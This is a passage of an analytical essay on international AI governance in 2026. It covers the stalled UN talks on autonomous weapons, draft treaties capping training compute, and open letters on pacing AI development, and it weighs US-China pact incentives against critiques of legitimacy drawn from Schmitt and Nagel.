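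The conference ended early on 21 November after a night of bargaining. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. More than 100 states had favoured a treaty. Russia obstructed stronger terms and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

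Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. The experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, so a treaty remains possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). But Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity.

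### Consensus rule or missing community

The consensus rule affected the outcome in Geneva. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee, which decides by majority vote, had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Global political community did not weaken between October and November, but in Geneva a few governments could block what most others wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the two bodies have different members and a government risks less by supporting a resolution than by starting negotiations.

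States without a common identity often adopt treaty texts by a two-thirds vote, and the parties to the weapons convention could in principle do the same. The lack of a political community therefore also does not explain why they use the consensus rule. Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, and that a treaty without them would achieve little.

Yet the same parties, working by consensus, banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, although a Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale. They had no more of a common identity then than they do now. Armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Russia and the United States expect much more from autonomous weapons and want fewer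 limits on developing them.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. The same drone can wait for a human to approve each strike or choose targets by itself, depending on its software. An inspector could not be sure how it would behave after the next update. A government may therefore refuse a ban it cannot verify, even if it would accept one that its rivals obeyed.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without Russia and the United States, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would then no longer be bound by the consensus rule. The mine treaty changed conduct, and its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

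A majority vote could therefore produce a treaty on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but it could not make the main military powers join or stay. A political community might lead them to do so, and so might a rule that armies could verify and that required them to give up less. The talks do not show which of these the reluctant governments would need.

### Who "we" are in these texts

At Bletchley and Paris, governments used "we" to mean the countries that accepted each statement, and they resolved to cooperate on particular subjects. This might be a thin "we" in Gilbert's sense, because each government gained some standing to complain if another abandoned a promised project. None agreed to accept majority decisions or to take on burdens for the others.

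Guterres used a much larger "we" when the Dialogue opened. He said the question was whether "we will govern it together – or let it govern us" (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). He seems to have meant everyone, but the Dialogue gave seats to governments, invited other groups to take part, and could not decide anything on humanity's behalf. When Xi said in Washington that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI, he was calling on only two countries, the smallest "we" of all, although these two could affect the development of advanced AI more than most of the others combined.

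The OECD, UNESCO and General Assembly texts refer mainly to members, states or the organisation itself. UNESCO's members went furthest in describing a human community, but few changes by governments can be traced to that description. Such wording has so far been a poor predictor of what states will do. The clearest practical results came from narrower work, such as the OECD's definition of AI and two allied governments' testing of models.

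### Do declarations prepare the ground or replace action?

People who defend declarations argue that governments need a common vocabulary and some practice at working together before they can negotiate a treaty. The history of AI diplomacy partly supports this. The Global Digital Compact led to the UN panel and Dialogue within two years. The experts on autonomous weapons began with general principles and now have a mandate to develop an instrument. Governments also adopted a protocol limiting ozone-depleting chemicals only two years after a convention that set no limits.

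Critics reply that a declaration lets governments appear to act, which reduces the pressure on them to do more. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained after the Geneva talks that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Delay is especially harmful here because armies are already starting to use the weapons, and a government finds it harder to give up a weapon that its soldiers rely on.

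If declarations help governments reach shared rules later, successive texts should usually demand more or attract more of the most important states. A series of summits on military AI, separate from the Geneva talks, has instead lost support. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use. China did not endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The general AI summits regained American support in New Delhi, but the text focused less on catastrophic risks than earlier ones had.

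This decline doesn't prove that declarations replace action, because governments might have done even less without them, and a new American administration explains part of the change. The declarations that produced results mostly assigned a definite task, such as setting up a panel or writing a scientific report, but none of those tasks required a government to give up a weapon or a commercial advantage. The mandate agreed in Geneva will be a harder test of the optimistic view. By 2028 the experts have to recommend whether states should be legally bound, and Russia and the United States will still be able to block the decision.

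## Proposed international limits on the most advanced AI

Governments have adopted texts on AI, but none of them limits how capable a system may become. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company executives have proposed such limits in draft treaties, open letters and essays. Most of these proposals appeal to the interests of all humanity, but few require humanity to be a political community. Some require agreement only among the states that can build the most capable systems, while others require nearly every state to agree.

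### The draft treaties

Developers train an AI model by running arithmetic operations on thousands of chips for weeks or months. A treaty can limit the number of operations, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which outside researchers think was trained with about twenty times that many operations.

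Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report where their large concentrations of chips are, and negotiate later about admitting outside investigators. Any state could join, and the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two states such as Iceland and Fiji could therefore bring it into force without limiting any advanced system. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring ratification by states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled.

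*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting instead with the United States and China, which would form an executive council that other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could still use existing AI. The ban might last for decades, until researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely.

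The most ambitious plan comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, want states to agree quickly on general aims and then negotiate separate protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. A protocol on safety would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the whole world:

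- **Negligible risk:** no common rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build it until better safeguards exist.

A council would set the thresholds and could impose sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every state. The council would be close to an authority over states, like the one the American and Soviet governments failed to create for the atomic bomb in 1946. If the United States and China could each veto its decisions, the council could not restrain either of them. Without vetoes, each would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security.

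Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want states to promise to share the profits of advanced AI before anyone has earned them. A government may agree more readily while it doesn't yet know whether its own companies will win. Such a promise would make richer countries bear costs for poorer ones, even if their people don't yet see each other as fellow citizens. But a country that already expects its companies to win has less reason to agree.

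Scholars connected with the Technical University of Munich have drafted the Munich Convention on AI, data and human rights. It mainly covers how people use AI, not how capable the systems are allowed to become, so it resembles the human rights covenants of 1966 more than an arms treaty. Like those covenants, it would probably depend on courts and campaigners inside each country.

### Open letters and essays

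The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 by scientists, former heads of government and others, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not list the limits. The deadline was very short for a treaty among nearly 200 states. Three states can sometimes agree faster, as in 1963, when the final talks on the nuclear test ban lasted less than two weeks, although negotiators had worked on the subject for years.

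An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify whose public must agree, a question also left open when scientists demanded consensus for heritable gene editing. One country could keep the ban in place for all if every country's public must agree, and Americans could end it for everyone if their agreement is enough.

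In 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to prepare to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies and governments will be unable to slow down together unless they lay the groundwork first. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI progress at some point.

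That September, the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed to begin at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now helping to build its successors, and that developers needed more time to make each generation safe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
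3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The "we" in his title therefore starts with one company, which committed itself to the evaluators alone, and includes China last. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same preference in an earlier essay, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. In that November's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for American laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

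| Proposal | Who has to agree | Main limit | How others could check | How it would begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Any willing states | No AI trained above 10²⁴ operations | Self-reporting, with inspections to be negotiated | Second ratification |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' protocol | A core group, eventually every state | Depends on the risk | An international agency | A general convention first |
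| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The United States and China, then nearly all states | No new training above 10²⁴ operations | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence agencies | In stages |
| Red lines call | Governments in general | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | By the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement | Not specified | No superintelligence until two conditions are met | Not specified | Not specified |
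| Amodei's plan | Companies, then democracies, then China | A slower pace | Evaluators inside companies | One company's promise |

### Metzl's global consciousness

The clearest example of someone asking people to see themselves differently is Jamie Metzl, a writer and former official of the US National Security Council. In *Can AI Foster a Global Consciousness?*, he argues that competition between countries has prevented them from dealing with global dangers, and that people need a collective consciousness and purpose, which AI could help create. Writing and printing spread the great religions, and believers already consult chatbots trained on the Quran or the Bhagavad Gita. Metzl imagines an algorithm that studies all of humanity's recorded traditions and writes a manifesto on how to balance people's duties to their own communities with their duties to everyone else. Some people might come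 to regard the manifesto as they regard the Talmud.

His main evidence is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from thousands of human games and then played a move that experts first took for a mistake. The move was excellent, and human players learned from it. But Go has an agreed definition of winning, while people disagree about how much a Norwegian owes a Nigerian. The Talmud also gained its authority from communities that studied and argued over it for centuries. A company or government would have to choose the manifesto's sources and instructions, and people in other countries might reasonably see the result as propaganda.

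Metzl's proposal would also be slow. Europeans have had shared institutions for more than seventy years and still only partly think of themselves as one people. Amodei feared that dangerous swarms of AI agents might be six to twelve months away. If he is even roughly right, a global consciousness could not develop in time to produce the first limits.

### A pact between two states

In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, Wolf (2026) says a pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel safer. Whether the two would keep it depends on what each gains by cheating and how much each can see of what the other is doing. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models the problem as a race between two players. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's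 advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. Both may also prefer to pause but fear that the other will not.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a pact could hold or fail. Suppose the winner of the race gains 10, the loser loses 10, and each state loses 100 if there is a disaster. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one state races alone, and 15 per cent if both race and cut corners. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for each state.

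| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −19, B −1 |
| **A races** | A −1, B −19 | A −15, B −15 |

Both states do best if both hold back, so neither would break the pact if it trusted the other. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in the table. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a state is more than 80 per cent sure its rival is doing the same. Either friendship between the states or inspections could provide that confidence.

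If the prize rises from 10 to 12, racing alone is worth 0.8, so a state would gain by cheating even on a rival it fully trusted. Inspection can still preserve the pact if the rival would notice in time and start racing too, because the cheating state would then end up with −15 instead of 0.8.

### What each side would have to see

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because few companies make them and developers need thousands. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies to find existing ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

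It is harder to see what the chips are doing. Satellites could count missile launchers for the SALT agreements, but a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express points out. Inspectors would therefore need regular access to the chips, at least until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into them. Scher and colleagues concede that inspection could leak sensitive information. The inspectors would also be in the data centres all the time, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree in 1963 on even a handful of inspections a year.

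Improvements in training methods may leave no physical trace. Suppose a Chinese laboratory secretly doubled the efficiency of training every year. After three years, a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take nearly 8 × 10²⁴, without any more chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid some research for this reason and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Evaluators inside companies, as in Amodei's first step, might also notice such improvements, but each government would have to trust the evaluators in the other country's companies.

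### When a third state catches up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next state might catch up in a couple of years. That state could start from existing models. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese models that anyone can download already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

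In the example above, suppose a third state, C, puts the chance of disaster from racing alone at 5 per cent instead of 10. It then expects to gain 4.5 by racing, while A and B each expect to lose 19 if C races. They could pay C 5 to join the pact and still be much better off, or threaten sanctions that would outweigh its expected gain. But paying C might lead a fourth state to start a programme just to be paid to stop it. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, imposing sanctions on states that stay out, and disrupting dangerous projects if nothing else works.

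The pact would also need the places that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. South Korean and Japanese companies supply other essential parts. The smallest workable agreement may therefore have about half a dozen parties, far fewer than the Montreal Protocol's 198.

Governments without leading AI companies have begun to ask for more than this. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for compulsory independent testing of new frontier models before release, and for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could verify compliance. More than 20 leaders endorsed the call, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Singapore's foreign minister suggested a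 UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The United States, China and India did not sign.

These governments do have some power, because AI companies want to sell in their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members admit only AI systems that have passed safety tests and independent audits. They could do this without American or Chinese consent. However, the rule would not cover a system that a company never sold, and the company could use that system to build its successor.

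### Refusal in Washington and Beijing's suspicion

President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. He later told reporters why he did not want closer cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (The Irish Times).

Trump's position can be rational for a government that expects to win and thinks the danger is small. In the example, suppose American officials put their country's chance of winning an open race at 80 per cent and the chance of disaster at 3 per cent. The race is worth about 2.8 to the United States, so the American government would reject even a perfectly verified pact. China would expect to lose about 8.8. The two results add up to −6, because the prize passes from one country to the other while the disaster would harm both. An American government that cared as much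 about Chinese losses as its own would therefore choose the pact.

A sense of community could make a difference in this way, but so would a change of mind about the danger. If American officials thought the chance of disaster was above about 6 per cent, they would prefer the pact even if they did not care about China at all. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become feasible only after a crisis has made the consequences of inaction obvious. The test ban did follow the Cuban missile crisis. But governments might blame each other for an AI disaster, or it might be too large to recover from.

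China's government says it favours a consensus-based framework under the UN, but it has not offered to stop its own companies either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and supports restricting chip sales to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling his plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Export controls may strengthen the American bargaining position, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the Americans want a pact between equals. According to The New Indian Express, the Leuven model suggests that a state trying to catch up stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls.

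### Dean Ball's case for starting at home

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that any lasting global regime is possible and would put domestic and private governance first. He has proposed that governments license private bodies to set safety standards for AI companies. A company that chose to meet one body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits. If one set of standards worked badly, companies and governments could compare it with others, whereas a mistake in a single world treaty would be hard to correct.

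A global regime would also give governments more control over AI, which they might misuse. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball discusses a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which would not let the department use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company's AI a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms under foreign control. Officials with the power to license every large data centre could put much more pressure on a company.

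Private standards in one country do not stop a rival from racing, though, and a company under competitive pressure may choose the least demanding body. These standards are more convincing as preparation for a treaty than as a replacement for one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but want the United States to develop ways of verifying an agreement between parties that distrust each other. The American government could hardly prove to China that American companies were complying with such an agreement if it could not find out what those companies were doing.

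### Schmitt's warning about humanity

A pact between the United States and China might work well and still be illegitimate, because it would bind billions of people who had no say in it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave one reason to worry in *The Concept of the Political* (1932). He held that a political group exists only where people can distinguish friends from enemies, so humanity as a whole can't be one, because it has no enemy on this planet. Adapting a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, he warned that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He argued that a state that claims to fight for humanity is still fighting for itself, under a name its opponent has an equal right to use. The opponent is then treated as an enemy of the human race, against whom any cruelty seems permissible.

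If the United States and China stopped all large training runs and Brazil then built a data centre to train its own model, the two governments could call Brazil a threat to human survival and sabotage the site. They might be sincere, but they could make the same claim just to protect their companies from a competitor. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would strengthen this suspicion, because American and Chinese companies could keep selling existing models that Brazil would not be allowed to match. Vyshinsky had a similar worry in 1948 about talk of the sovereignty of mankind.

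Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and its crimes show that a government can be just as cruel in the name of one nation as in the name of humanity. Weak groups also appeal to humanity, as Black Americans did when they petitioned the UN in 1947, and they have no armies to use in its name. In a 1995 essay, Habermas replied to Schmitt that the remedy is to turn moral claims into law. A court must state the charge, hear the accused and follow fixed procedures, which protects the accused from a self-appointed defender of humanity.

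Habermas's reply suggests how to make a pact on AI safer for outsiders. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to abuse than a ban on "threats to humanity", because inspectors can check whether a country such as Brazil has exceeded it. Someone other than the two founders should establish the facts before anyone imposes sanctions. But the founders would be the two most powerful states in the world, and the procedure would still be weak if they could ignore it.

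### Nagel's path through injustice

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel was less troubled by an unjust beginning. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that the full demands of justice apply among people under a common authority that forces them to obey and claims to act in their name. The world has no such authority, and Nagel expected one to develop, if at all, because powerful states would find it useful. It would be illegitimate at first, but once it existed people could demand that it treat them fairly. He concluded that "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". He was thinking of national states, many of which began through conquest and became democracies only after their subjects fought for a share of power.

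On this view, people excluded from an American and Chinese pact on AI might still have reason to want it, since they would have no vote without it either, and it would create an inspectorate and a council that Brazilians and Nigerians could later demand to join. Cass-Beggs and colleagues observe that a small and unrepresentative group in rich countries already makes decisions about AI that may endanger everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes a similar complaint about the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House that September, which let the companies police themselves and gave governments of the Global South no role.

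Several philosophers have disputed Nagel's premise. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in 2006 that bodies such as the World Trade Organization, though not states, must at least consider the interests of the people they affect and justify their decisions to them. If that is right, the founders of an AI pact would owe Brazil a hearing from the first day. A. J. Julius pointed out that Nagel's view seems to have the strange implication that rulers who never claim to act in their subjects' name owe them less than rulers who do. Two great powers could then avoid the demands of justice by presenting their pact as pure self-interest.

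Nagel's prediction is also uncertain. Some institutions have become fairer. Dozens of former colonies gained seats in the UN General Assembly, and the European Parliament has won powers it lacked at first. But the five permanent members of the Security Council still have the vetoes they gave themselves in 1945, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Outsiders gained influence where new members received votes, but little where the founders could block changes to their own privileges. A council on AI in which the United States and China each held a permanent veto would probably develop like the Security Council.

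An expiry date would give the outsiders more leverage, because the founders would need their consent again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had one, and when its first 25 years ended in 1995, the members without nuclear weapons could have agreed to extend it only for a fixed period. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for new disarmament promises, which the nuclear powers have largely failed to keep.
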